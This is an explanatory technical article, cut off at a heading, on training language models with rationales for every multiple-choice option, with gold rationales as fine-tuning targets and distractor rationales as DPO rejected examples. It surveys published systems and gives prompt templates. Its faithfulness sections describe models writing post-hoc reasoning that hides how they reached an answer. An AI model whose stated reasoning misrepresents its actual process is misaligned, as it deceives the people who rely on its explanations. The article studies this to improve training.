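# Training a language model on rationales for every answer choice: correct rationales as fine-tuning targets, incorrect ones as rejected examples

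## What the method does and the terms it needs

A large language model can write a justification for almost any answer to a multiple-choice question, including the wrong ones. One training method uses this ability by having a model write a rationale (an explanation in ordinary language of why an answer is right) for every option. The rationale for the option marked correct in the answer key is used as an example to imitate in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The other rationales are used as examples to move away from in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse text.

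For example, one question in CommonsenseQA, a widely used test of everyday knowledge, is "Where do you put your grapes just before checking out?" The options are mouth, grocery cart, super market, fruit basket and fruit market. Grocery cart is the gold answer, the one the answer key marks as correct, and the other four are distractors. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, wanted the distractors to be tempting. They took sets of three concepts that have the same relation to a starting concept in ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, and asked crowd workers to write questions that only one of the three would answer. For each question, the worker then picked a fourth option from ConceptNet and invented a fifth, which had to look plausible but still be easy for a person to dismiss.

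The rationales in this table are invented illustrations, shorter than a model's would usually be.

| Option | Illustrative rationale | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| mouth | Shoppers often taste a grape while they queue. The last place a grape goes before the till is the mouth. | rejected text in a DPO pair |
| grocery cart | Checking out means paying at the till. Shoppers wheel unpaid goods to the till in a cart, so the grapes go in the grocery cart. | SFT target, and chosen text in every DPO pair |
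| super market | Grapes stay inside the shop until someone pays for them. Just before checkout they are still in the super market. | rejected text in a DPO pair |
| fruit basket | Grapes bruise easily and a basket protects them. A careful shopper puts them in a fruit basket before paying. | rejected text in a DPO pair |
| fruit market | The freshest grapes come from a fruit market, and a market has a till. The grapes are at the fruit market before checking out. | rejected text in a DPO pair |

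Every statement in the super market rationale is true, but the rationale fails because the question asks where a shopper puts the grapes, and nobody puts grapes in a super market in that sense. So a wrong-option rationale is any text that argues for a distractor, even if all its statements are true.

One question yields one SFT target and up to four DPO pairs. CommonsenseQA has 9,741 training questions, so it could yield 9,741 targets and up to 38,964 pairs. The real numbers will usually be lower because the developer first filters the rationales for quality. A rationale for the gold answer may be too poor to imitate, and one for a distractor may be too silly to teach the model anything. The developer then trains the model with SFT, followed by DPO, and tests whether it answers new questions more accurately. A separate test measures whether the trained model's rationales are related to how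 it reaches its answers.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, ran much of this sequence on survey questions. They told GPT-5.4 which option a respondent had chosen and had it write 60 to 120 words of first-person reasoning leading to that choice. They used these texts in the SFT targets and on both sides of the DPO pairs for models of seven to eight billion parameters. Because opinion questions have no gold answer, the mix of demographic groups in the training data determined which option counted as better, and the experiment could not measure whether the procedure makes a model more accurate.

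### SFT, DPO and the reference model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. Given a prompt and the words so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. After the grapes question, all five rationales in the table have some probability, and so does gibberish. The model writes an answer by drawing one text from this probability distribution, and training changes the distribution.

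SFT does so by imitation. The training program presents the question followed by the target text, and adjusts the model's parameters to make each token of the target more probable. The arithmetic is the same whether a person or a machine wrote the target. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of building its Llama 3 models, describes an SFT stage that used many model-written targets, followed by a DPO stage.

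DPO needs two texts for the same prompt, a chosen one and a rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it to raise the probability of the chosen text relative to the rejected one. It measures the change against a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. Suppose training makes the grocery cart rationale twice as probable as it is under the reference model, and the mouth rationale half as probable. The ratio between the two has grown by a factor of four, and DPO rewards that growth. The ratio would grow by the same factor if the grocery cart rationale's probability stayed the same and the mouth rationale's fell to a quarter, so DPO does not guarantee that the chosen text becomes more probable in absolute terms. DPO is also designed to keep the trained model from drifting too far from the reference model.

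In the original method, the reference model produces both texts and people choose the one they prefer. Here the answer key determines which text is preferred, and the texts may come from another model or a different prompt. Text is on-policy if the model being trained would itself produce it from the training prompt. A rationale defending "mouth" is probably off-policy, because a competent model given only the question would almost never write one.

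### Rationales written to order and rationales written freely

A model writes an answer-conditioned rationale after it is told which option to argue for. It writes an answer-blind rationale from the question and options alone and reaches its own answer, which the developer then compares with the key. The full set in the table more or less has to be answer-conditioned. If it weren't told which option to defend, a model with some knowledge of shops would argue for the grocery cart nearly every time, and most of the distractors would have no rationale.

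The prompt in *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), a study of how such texts sway readers, asks for a rationale "in favour of the plausibility of the choice, no matter what". A prompt can ask the model to argue for an option without revealing whether that option is correct. *PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) prompted for one rationale per option without indicating the gold answer, whereas *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the grapes question in a prompt that marked grocery cart as correct. Both kinds of prompt produce answer-conditioned rationales, because the model is given the conclusion before it writes the reasons.

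The effect of showing a model the answer before it writes a rationale depends on the task. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had the same model write solutions to the same problems with and without the answer, kept only the solutions that ended in the correct answer, and trained on each set separately. The answer-conditioned set produced a weaker model in mathematics and code, but the researchers found no penalty on multiple-choice benchmarks. They conditioned only on gold answers, so the result bears on the SFT targets. They did not test rationales for wrong options.

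The phrase "negative rationale" also causes confusion. In *See, Think, Learn* (2025), it means an explanation of why a wrong option is wrong. *TinyThinker* (2024) has such explanations for the grapes question. Its explanation for the fruit basket is that people typically use one to store grapes at home. This reasoning is correct, so a model could safely imitate it. A wrong-option rationale is instead an argument *for* the fruit basket, so a model that imitated it would learn a mistake.

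### Supporting the gold answer, being sound, being faithful

A rationale supports the gold answer if it argues for the option marked correct in the answer key. It is sound if its statements are true and its conclusion follows from them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and they separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A good rationale might have all four properties, which is perhaps why people confuse them, but none of the first three implies either of the other two.

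Take support without soundness. "Grocery carts are refrigerated and grapes spoil in the warmth, so the grapes go in the grocery cart" reaches the gold answer from a falsehood, and an answer key cannot catch it, because the key covers only the final choice. Such cases are common. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over supplied documents, 49.5% of the reasoning texts with at least one step untrue to the document still ended in the correct answer. (*GRACE* uses the word "unfaithful" for these steps, but there it means untrue to the source text, not to the model's own workings.)

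A rationale can be sound without supporting the gold answer only if the answer key is flawed or the question is ambiguous. For example, a guest checking out of a hotel might reasonably leave the grapes in a fruit basket. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024) reports how plausible people found the options of 250 questions from CommonsenseQA and a similar dataset. For CommonsenseQA, the gold answers had a mean rating of 4.23 and the highest-rated options had a mean of 4.33, so people sometimes rated a distractor above the gold answer. The gap is small and the key is mostly reliable, but some of the rationales that the method rejects as incorrect will be better than that label suggests.

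A rationale can be sound and support the gold answer without being faithful. Suppose a model picks grocery cart only because "grocery" and "checking out" often occur close together in its training text, then writes a rationale about paying at the till. The rationale is unfaithful because it leaves out the word association that produced the answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a warning from the researcher Camburu against confusing a description of how a model decided with a correct argument for the task. A rationale can also be faithful when the answer is wrong, as when a model interprets "checking out" as leaving a hotel, works its way to the fruit basket and reports each step.

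Post-hoc rationalization is reasoning written to reach a conclusion that was already fixed. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gathers evidence of it, including cases where researchers biased models towards incorrect answers and the models then wrote detailed reasoning to support those answers. It also describes models that write down an erroneous step but still arrive at the right answer. Following the written steps literally would have led to a different answer, so some of the computation must have happened outside the text.

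Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two experts label the reasoning of four models as faithful or unfaithful. Of the right answers, 605 had faithful reasoning and 185 unfaithful; of the wrong answers, 189 had faithful reasoning and 204 unfaithful. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, recounted the released data and got 682, 107, 281 and 233 in the same order. By either count, only a little over half of the texts had both a right answer and faithful reasoning.

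The faithfulness labels warrant some caution. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the model's internal path cannot be observed, and their experts relied on visible signs such as skipped steps. Their counts are good evidence that correctness and apparent faithfulness diverge, but weaker evidence of how often they do.

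When a model writes an answer-conditioned rationale, the prompt supplies the answer. The mouth rationale in the table therefore does not misreport a decision to answer "mouth", since the model made no such decision. Faithfulness becomes a real concern only later, when the trained model chooses its own answers and gives reasons for them.

### Why anyone trains a model this way

Answer keys are plentiful, but few include written reasoning. Talmor and colleagues spent a total of $0.33 per question to produce 12,247 questions with answer options and gold answers but no explanations. Paying people to write the reasoning is expensive, and Zelikman and colleagues consider it infeasible to do so for every problem of interest. A model can generate the reasoning for the cost of running the model.

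The method uses the wrong options because SFT on correct reasoning alone gives the model no examples of errors. *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents* (2025) says that, for agents that look things up, SFT imitates good examples without explicitly modelling the less-preferred alternatives. The grocery cart rationale, for example, explains that carts hold unpaid goods, but not that "super market" is a near miss, or why. Distractors supply the errors without extra labelling. In CommonsenseQA, people designed them to tempt other people, so they may not match the mistakes a given model tends to make.

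The main doubt about the method is that a rationale written for an assigned answer argues for that answer rather than recording the reasoning that led to it. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting mismatch, in which the model learns from rationales whose writer could see the answer but must then reason without seeing it.

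## Prompting a model to justify every option

A developer can collect the rationales by calling the model separately for each option or by asking for a single response that covers all the options. The grapes question takes five calls or one, and the CommonsenseQA training set takes 48,705 calls or 9,741. More importantly, in the published systems, separate calls produce an argument for each option, while a single response judges whether each option is correct. Only an argument for an incorrect option can serve as a rejected example.

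### One call per option

PINTO, the system by Wang and colleagues, makes a separate call for each option. Its rationales come from GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters. The researchers kept the model's parameters frozen and steered it only through the prompt. The CommonsenseQA prompt opens with seven demonstrations, each containing a question, its options, the words "The answer is", the gold answer and a short human-written rationale. In one demonstration, the question is what people use to absorb extra ink from a fountain pen, and the text after the options is "The answer is blotter. Blotting paper absorbs liquids like ink well."

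After the demonstrations, the prompt contains the new question, its options, and "The answer is" followed by one option. For the grapes question, the prompt could end with "The answer is mouth." GPT-NeoX continues the pattern by writing a reason. The program then does the same for grocery cart and the other three options. Decoding is greedy, meaning the model always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt always gives the same rationale. Every option appears after the same words, and the prompt doesn't indicate which one is gold.

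The grapes question is one of the seven demonstrations, with "grocery cart" as the answer. Anyone who reuses the prompt has to remove that demonstration before generating rationales for the grapes question. Otherwise, the prompt will already contain a rationale for "grocery cart" when the model generates one for "mouth".

Wang and colleagues wanted one rationale per option because a rationale usually gives away its answer. For example, a reader who has not seen the question can still guess "grocery cart" from a text about wheeling unpaid goods to the till in a cart. If there is only one rationale, the model that writes it has in effect chosen the answer, and the model that reads it merely recovers that choice. With one rationale per option, the reading model makes the choice after scoring them all.

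*NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020) addresses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Kumar and Talukdar argued that a model that learns to explain the correct label has to infer the label first, so its explanation resembles post-hoc rationalization even when it comes before the label. They trained three copies of GPT-2, each on human explanations for one label, and had all three write an explanation for every pair of sentences. Another model then read the three explanations and chose a label. Even a failed argument could help it choose. In their example, an argument for entailment reads "A dog is a cat", which is good evidence for contradiction.

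They also saw that human explanations for different labels tend to follow different templates, so the choosing model could recognise an entailment explanation by its form and ignore its content. To prevent this, they added training examples in which the model had to score the real explanation above explanations of the same form from other sentence pairs. A developer who prompts differently for gold answers and distractors risks the same problem, because the trained model may learn to tell the two kinds of rationale apart by their phrasing.

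Natural language inference always uses the same three labels, but the options in CommonsenseQA change with every question, so a separate generator for each label would not work. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead included the option in a generator's input and had it write an explanation for each one. They also found that a model could identify the correct CommonsenseQA answer from a human explanation alone about 85% of the time. They did not consider giving away the answer a fault in an explanation, but the
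 result supports the worry about committing to an answer early.

Both of these earlier systems learned from large sets of human explanations. PINTO needs only the seven in its prompt, but it assumes that GPT-NeoX will produce accurate knowledge for an option if and only if the option is correct. True facts that support a wrong answer should be hard to find.

The researchers' examples show how this can fail. For a question about where to put leftover cake, the rationale for "refrigerator" was that a refrigerator stores food, and the rationale for "oven" was that people bake cakes in an oven. Both statements are true, and the oven rationale fails only because baking has nothing to do with leftovers. Another question was whether every astronaut has survived their space journey. After "The answer is yes", GPT-NeoX wrote that astronauts had died in space and mentioned the Challenger disaster,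 which is accurate but supports "no". A developer who used this text as a rejected example would be training the model away from good reasoning.

In PINTO, a much smaller model, T5-Base, reads the rationales and answers the question. It receives the question, all the options and one option's rationale, and computes a score for that option:

score = average log-probability of the option's tokens, given the question, the options and the rationale

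The option with the highest score becomes the answer. A model trained only on the answer key could ignore the rationales and rely on word associations between the question and the options. To discourage this, the researchers also trained T5 on examples where they hid the whole rationale or replaced 30% of its tokens with random ones. In these examples they spread some of the target probability evenly over all the options, so T5 learned to be less confident when the rationale was missing or garbled. If they spread a fifth of the probability over the five options in the grapes question, for example, the target would be 84% for grocery cart and 4% for each distractor.

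PINTO answered 61.7% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly, against 58.7% for the same T5 model trained without rationales. Training on intact rationales alone gave 59.5%, so most of the gain came from training on damaged ones. With a larger reader, RoBERTa-Large, most of the gain came from the intact rationales, which alone raised accuracy from 71.4% to 74.0%. The damaged ones added less than a point. T5 also gained 3.0 points on OpenBookQA, 2.8 on StrategyQA and 2.2 on QASC, three other question-answering datasets. The StrategyQA gain is doubtful because accuracy varied by about as much between runs.

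Generating the rationales with a much larger model barely improved accuracy. T5 scored 61.1% on CommonsenseQA when given rationales from GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and 61.3% when given rationales from GPT-3, with 175 billion. T5 may have been too small to benefit from better reasoning, or the gain from rationales may have come from simpler cues, such as which words appeared next to which option.

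Training on the damaged rationales also raised PINTO's score on leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), the measure from Hase and colleagues' paper. LAS measures how much better another model predicts the reader's answer when it sees the rationale as well as the question. The score is the average of the improvement for rationales that give away the answer and the improvement for those that don't. PINTO scored 24.2 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 18.8 for the version trained only on intact rationales.

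In all three systems, a second model reads the rationales while answering. None of the systems trains a model to avoid writing rationales for wrong options, so their accuracy gains are not evidence that SFT or DPO on such rationales will work. They do provide a tested way to produce the rationales, and each rationale stands alone as a reply to the question, as a DPO pair requires.

### One response that covers every option

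In *Thought-Path Contrastive Learning via Premise-Oriented Data Augmentation for Logical Reading Comprehension* (AAAI 2025), Wang, Jian and Yang had a model analyse all the options in one response. For their framework, PODA, they used two sets of exam questions based on passages: ReClor, with 6,138 questions from tests such as the LSAT and GMAT, and LogiQA 2.0, with 15,708 from the Chinese civil service exam.

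GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the training rationales in a fixed format. Each response starts with a numbered list of the passage's premises. It then analyses each option and marks it as supported by the premises, contradicted by them or unrelated to them. The last paragraph compares the options and states the answer. In one example, the task is to choose a hypothesis that explains why, according to the passage, the people who were best at completing visual patterns used the least energy in their brain neurons. The response marks an option about athletes as unrelated. It marks the option that people good at such patterns have more energy-efficient neural connections as supported by premise 2.

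The prompt did not reveal the correct answer, but when the model reached a wrong conclusion, the researchers sometimes gave it the answer and had it revise its reasoning. The data therefore include both rationales written without the answer and rationales revised with it.

Wang, Jian and Yang trained three open models with the new method and compared them with the same models trained on LogiCoT, an earlier dataset in which GPT-4 explains only the correct option. On ReClor, Llama 3 8B scored 71.0% with the new method and 62.7% with LogiCoT, while Mistral 7B scored 71.2% and 61.9%. On LogiQA 2.0, Llama scored 58.8% with the new method and 54.1% with LogiCoT, while Mistral scored 60.3% and 54.3%. But these comparisons exaggerate the value of analysing every option, because the new method also added training questions and a second training objective.

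The extra questions come from rewriting passages so that a distractor becomes correct. In the brain example, one distractor says that the best performers got more satisfaction from the patterns. GPT-4 wrote a new premise saying this, then a new passage around it. The researchers kept a rewritten passage only if GPT-4, answering the question afresh, chose the intended option. This gave them 5,075 more questions for ReClor and 13,477 for LogiQA 2.0.

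The second objective, thought-path contrastive learning, compares the model's analyses of an option under the old and new passages. Of the four options, two are wrong under both passages and two change status. Training makes the internal representations of the two analyses more similar for an option that stays wrong than for an option that changes status:

loss = −log σ((s − d) / τ)

Here s is the similarity for an option that stays wrong, d is the similarity for an option that changes status, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and τ is a constant set to 0.1. The loss is about 0.31 when s is 0.8 and d is 0.7, and about 0.02 when s is 0.9 and d is 0.5. The formula resembles the DPO loss, but it compares similarities and does not mark any text as rejected.

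The researchers removed the components in turn to see what each one added. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with components added from left to right.

| Model and test | Correct option only | + analysis of wrong options | + rewritten passages | + contrastive objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, ReClor | 50.3 | 52.2 | 56.7 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, ReClor | 64.0 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 71.0 |
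| Mistral 7B, ReClor | 64.8 | 67.4 | 69.6 | 71.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, LogiQA 2.0 | 44.5 | 45.5 | 48.6 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, LogiQA 2.0 | 53.1 | 54.8 | 57.1 | 58.8 |
| Mistral 7B, LogiQA 2.0 | 55.2 | 57.0 | 58.6 | 60.3 |

Analysing the wrong options added between 1.0 and 2.5 points, roughly a fifth to two fifths of the total improvement. The effect is modest but appears in all six comparisons, each averaged over three runs. Some of it may come from length, because a response that covers four options gives the model more text to learn from and lets it reason at greater length when it answers. The experiment did not separate the effects of length and content.

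In the 2024 version of *Thought-Path Contrastive Learning via Premise-Oriented Data Augmentation for Logical Reading Comprehension*, student raters also judged these rationales more complete than LogiCoT's, scoring them 4.47 out of 5 against 2.93. Differences in coherence, relevance and factual accuracy were half a point or less.

PODA explains why a wrong option is wrong, as TinyThinker does, so its analyses work as SFT targets but not as rejected examples. A developer could pair a PODA-style analysis as the chosen text with a separate argument for a distractor as the rejected text, but the two would differ in layout as well as in reasoning. DPO might then teach the model little beyond the layout, such as numbering its premises.

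### When a model will not argue for a wrong answer

The astronaut rationale shows that naming an option does not guarantee an argument for it. This problem can be worse with models trained to be helpful assistants. Dai, Li and colleagues encountered it in *Beyond Imitation* (2024) while building EDIT, a method for training a small model on pairs of right and wrong reasoning. They published a revised version of the paper in 2025 as *Capture the Key in Reasoning to Enhance CoT Distillation Generalization*.

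The researchers first had GPT-3.5 solve questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult tasks, most of them multiple-choice. When it got an answer wrong, they asked again, adding the line "The correct answer is" followed by the gold answer, and it wrote a corrected solution. For questions it had answered correctly, they put a wrong answer in the same line. GPT-3.5 mostly kept writing correct reasoning instead of justifying the wrong answer, though the researchers do not say how often.

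They suggest that the questions may have been too easy for GPT-3.5 to be misled, or that its training on human feedback made it less likely to give unhelpful answers. They did not test either explanation. The wording may also have mattered. A model that can answer the question correctly may ignore the false statement "The correct answer is mouth", but it can follow the instruction "Make the case for mouth" without having to accept that answer as correct.

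The researchers worked around the problem with what they call a contrastive prompt. It shows three questions, each with a right response and a wrong one. The wrong responses are mistakes GPT-3.5 had made, and the right ones are its corrections. The prompt then gives a new question with its right response and leaves a space for the wrong one. The instructions are to give the most likely incorrect answer and a rationale for it. This produced 5,207 pairs, about one for each training question. In a manual check of 100 pairs, the reasoning supported the conclusion in 93.

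In one pair, George aims a dart at the high-scoring part of the board but loses his balance. The dart slips from his hand and lands there anyway. The question is whether he hit it intentionally. The right response is no, because he lost control of the throw. The wrong response is yes, because he was aiming there and wanted to win. The two responses share most of their facts but connect them differently.

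This closeness is central to EDIT. On average, only about 4.7% of a text consists of what Dai and colleagues call key reasoning steps, the words that differ between the two versions. A program finds them by working out the smallest set of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. The small model, Llama 2 7B, first goes through SFT on the correct texts. The second stage then trains it on the differing words alone, and maximises this quantity:

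α × (log-probability of the key words in the right text) − β × (log-probability of the key words in the wrong text)

The researchers set α to 1 and β to 0.025, so the push towards the right words is much stronger than the push away from the wrong ones.

EDIT averaged 46.5% over five benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for SFT on GPT-3.5's original correct reasoning. Adding the corrected mistakes to SFT contributed 2.5 points of the gain, and training on key words contributed the other 2.2. Dataset size explains only part of the gain, since repeating the original examples to match the size of EDIT's dataset gave 42.8%. However, a method that trains on rationales and answers as separate tasks beat EDIT on AGIEval, a set of human exams (28.8% to 25.9%), and on the easier questions in ARC, a science test (68.5% to 64.1%).

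The incorrect rationales helped only a little, and the benefit was fragile. The average was 44.3% without the second stage. It stayed at 44.3% when the second stage only pushed the model away from the wrong words, rose to 45.0% when it only pushed the model towards the right words, and reached 46.5% when it did both. But doubling β to 0.05 lowered the average to 44.4%, so the gain needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

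Dai and colleagues also tried DPO on the same pairs, and average accuracy fell to 8.1%. The model gave an answer with no reasoning and then repeated itself without stopping. Dai and colleagues attribute this to DPO scoring whole texts when the paired texts shared most of their words. They report only one configuration, with ten passes through the data, so the settings may also have contributed. A prompt that produces near-copies suits EDIT's word-level training but could be a poor source of DPO pairs.

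To find out which mistakes were most useful, the researchers had GPT-3.5 sort them into errors of logic, knowledge and calculation, and trained on 412 pairs of each type. Logical errors gave 44.9%, knowledge errors 44.6% and calculation errors 44.5%, differences too small to guide the choice of data. The origin of the mistakes looks more important. The 1,402 pairs built from errors that GPT-3.5 had made unprompted gave 46.4%, slightly more than the 46.1% from 3,805 pairs built from errors it had made on request. So it makes sense to collect a model's natural errors first, and to prompt for wrong-option rationales where there are none.

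EDIT used a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, whose behaviour is a poor guide to what a model will do in late 2026. In the survey experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 wrote reasoning for answers it was assigned, but these were opinions, so it never had to defend a factual mistake. Developers should measure compliance on the model they plan to use, with a trial of perhaps a hundred questions. Removing each rationale's final sentence and asking a person or another model which option the rest supports is a better test than only checking that the text ends with the assigned option. Hase and colleagues used a similar test to detect explanations that reveal the answer, which is the desired result here. For example, if the rationale for "mouth" supports "grocery cart" without its last sentence, the model has not done what it was asked.

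### Prompts for the grapes question

The templates below adapt the published prompts with new wording, so they need a trial run before use on a full dataset.

For a model that only continues text, like GPT-NeoX, the PINTO format is enough. The developer puts about seven worked examples in front of it and changes the option in the last line for each call:

```
Question: Where do you put your grapes just before checking out?
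Options: mouth; grocery cart; super market; fruit basket; fruit market
The answer is mouth.
```

A model that follows instructions can take a direct assignment:

```
Question: Where do you put your grapes just before checking out?
Options: mouth; grocery cart; super market; fruit basket; fruit market
Assigned option: mouth

Make the most convincing case you can that the assigned option is
the best answer. It may be right or wrong. Write 40 to 60 words of
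reasoning, then end with "The answer is mouth." Do not mention the
assignment, express doubt or argue for another option.
```

If the model keeps drifting back to the grocery cart, the developer can try a contrastive prompt. Dai and colleagues let GPT-3.5 choose the wrong answer, which yields only one wrong-option rationale per question. This version names the distractor, so it can cover all four:

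```
Question: Where do you put your grapes just before checking out?
Options: mouth; grocery cart; super market; fruit basket; fruit market
Good response: Checking out means paying at the till. Shoppers wheel
unpaid goods to the till in a cart. The answer is grocery cart.
```

Write a flawed response to the same question, for a dataset that
teaches models to avoid mistakes. Make it about as long as the good
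response. Include a mistake that a careless reader might make, use
your own wording, and end with "The answer is super market."
```

The prompt includes a request for different wording because of the DPO collapse. Adding two or three pairs of good and flawed responses to other questions before this question would make the prompt more like the one that worked for EDIT.

For a single response in the style of PODA, the model has to supply its own premises, because the grapes question comes without a passage:

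```
Question: Where do you put your grapes just before checking out?
Options: mouth; grocery cart; super market; fruit basket; fruit market

List the facts that matter for this question and number them. For
each option, explain in one sentence whether the facts support it,
contradict it or have no bearing on it, and cite them by number.
Then compare the options briefly and end with "The answer is",
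followed by the best option.
```

Only the SFT targets can be written with either a "make the case for" or an "assess" prompt, and arguing towards a known answer can weaken these targets on some tasks. If the targets and the rejected texts come from different templates, they will probably differ in tone and layout, and DPO can learn those differences. The simplest precaution is to use the same assignment prompt for all five options, without telling the model which one is correct.

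All four templates show the full list of options. Wang and colleagues did the same in PINTO to make each rationale more distinctive. The trained model will also be given the list when it answers new questions. Without the list, a rationale for "super market" might never explain why it is a better answer than the cart. The drawback is that the list also shows the model the answer it would otherwise choose.

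A model writes from left to right, so the position of the answer matters. PINTO's format puts the answer first, which is harmless when the rationale is input to another model. But a model trained to write in this format would answer before giving its reasons, so the reasons could not affect its choice. The developer can move "The answer is mouth." to the end before training, or use the assignment prompt, which already puts it there. Wang and colleagues trained T5 to write GPT-NeoX's answer-blind rationales in both orders. With the answer first, accuracy on CommonsenseQA was higher (55.8% against 52.0%) but the LAS score was lower (6.9 against 11.3). Both versions were less accurate than T5 trained on answers alone, so putting the reasons first may tie them more closely to the answer without making the answer more accurate.

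Rationales should be the same length for every option. PINTO's demonstrations contain one to three short sentences, and PODA's responses run to several paragraphs. Forty to sixty words is enough for a question about grapes, while an LSAT passage needs more. If the model writes eighty words for "grocery cart" and twenty for "mouth", DPO may teach it to prefer long answers.

Temperature controls how much randomness there is in choosing each token. PINTO uses greedy decoding, which has no randomness and gives one repeatable rationale per option. Dai and colleagues set GPT-3.5's temperature to 0.2, which keeps the output close to the model's most probable wording, and Wang, Jian and Yang used 0.75 to get more variety. A developer who wants several candidates per option to pick the best from needs a temperature above zero. About 0.7 is a reasonable starting point, with the same value for the gold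 answer and the distractors.

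## How good the rationales for right and wrong options are

Current models can write convincing rationales for wrong options as well as right ones. Readers who see only a rationale for a wrong option often accept it, and in one large test models were easier to persuade than people. If people or models check the rationales before training, they may label persuasive but incorrect ones as correct.

### Accuracy, relevance and giving away the answer

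*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) is an early comparison of human and machine-written rationales that used much weaker models. Its human rationales for CommonsenseQA came from two collections. In CoS-E, crowd workers briefly explained the gold answer. In ECQA, they wrote longer rationales that also explain what is wrong with the distractors. The researchers then trained T5-Base, the small model that takes the rationales as input in PINTO, to imitate each collection. T5-Base was given only the question and options, so its rationales were answer-blind.

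For 120 questions, three workers read a human rationale beside one from T5. They judged whether each rationale supplied background knowledge that helps answer the question, and whether it gave the answer away. They found such knowledge in 63% of the human rationales from ECQA and 42% of T5's imitations. For CoS-E, the figures were 46% and 38%. The human rationales also gave away the answer more often (89% versus 64% for ECQA, and 52% versus 41% for CoS-E).

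An SFT target is supposed to end with the answer, so a rationale that reveals it is a problem only if it does nothing else. One of the researchers sorted 1,221 CoS-E rationales by hand and found that 45% revealed the answer without adding any knowledge. For a question about where to find a cheap book, the entire rationale was "discount shop retail shop". Another 44% neither revealed the answer nor added knowledge, including one that read "This word is most relevant".

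The ratings also depended on which text the workers saw beside each rationale. Workers found useful knowledge in 86% of the ECQA rationales when they saw them beside CoS-E text, but in only 63% of the same rationales beside T5 text. For CoS-E, the figure rose from 30% beside ECQA to 46% beside T5. Agreement between workers was moderate at best, and lowest on whether a text gave away the answer. Percentages from different rating exercises may therefore not be comparable.

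Newer models differ less from one another, at least on easy questions. In a preliminary test for *Arguments that Alter Minds*, four people compared rationales by GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3.1 models for 40 question-answer pairs about everyday social situations. GPT-4o got the most votes, but the readers said the rationales were so similar that choosing was hard. One of the Llama models has only eight billion parameters, so a developer may not need a large model for questions like these.

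Neither group of readers had to check whether the statements were true. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 explained the gold answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering academic and professional subjects, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked 827 of the explanations for soundness. Sonnet disputed the answer key for 93 questions and flagged the explanation as flawed for 87, including 51 where it also disputed the key. No human expert repeated the check, and two models from the same company may miss the same errors. Still, Sonnet found problems in about one in ten correct-option rationales from a strong 2026 model, and bad answer keys probably account for many of them.

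### Reasons to choose an option and reasons to reject it

A model can pick the right option without understanding what is wrong with the others. *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2023) tested for this using ReClor, one of the exam datasets in the PODA experiments. Crowd workers wrote a one-sentence reason for choosing each correct answer and for rejecting each incorrect option. Other workers then tried to match every reason to its option and succeeded for 3,828 of 4,800. About a fifth of the reasons were therefore too vague or missed the point, even though the writers had been carefully selected.

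The researchers turned the surviving reasons into 3,003 new multiple-choice questions. Each asks why a particular option is right or wrong, and the possible answers are the reasons written for the four options. On questions about the correct option, the best model, LLaMA 2 70B, scored 90.0% and people scored 93.0%. On questions about a wrong option, the best model, Flan-UL2, scored 59.1% and people scored 78.9%. People also did worse on wrong options, so part of the models' difficulty comes from the questions themselves.

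Questions about wrong options often contain a "not", which might have confused the models. To rule this out, Kawabata and Sugawara dropped the new questions and asked InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, to match each option with its reason. It was right 89.7% of the time for correct answers and 31.5% for wrong options, compared with 25% for guessing. Its accuracy on the original exam questions rose from 72.2% to 91.4% when the prompt included the reason for the correct answer, but fell to 66.0% when the prompt instead included reasons for rejecting the wrong options.

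InstructGPT also wrote rationales for 50 options. The researchers preferred the human-written rationale in 35 cases, mostly because the model missed reasons that the passage left implicit. When the passage stated the reason, the two rationales were close in quality.

Because these reasons argue against the distractors, Kawabata and Sugawara's results are weak evidence of how well a model can write a rejected example. They are more relevant to checking one, because a checker has to notice what is wrong with the option. The models tested date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones would almost certainly do better. It is not known whether current models still do worse on distractors, but the matching test is easy to run, and a developer can try it on whichever model will check the rationales.

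### How far a rationale can move a reader

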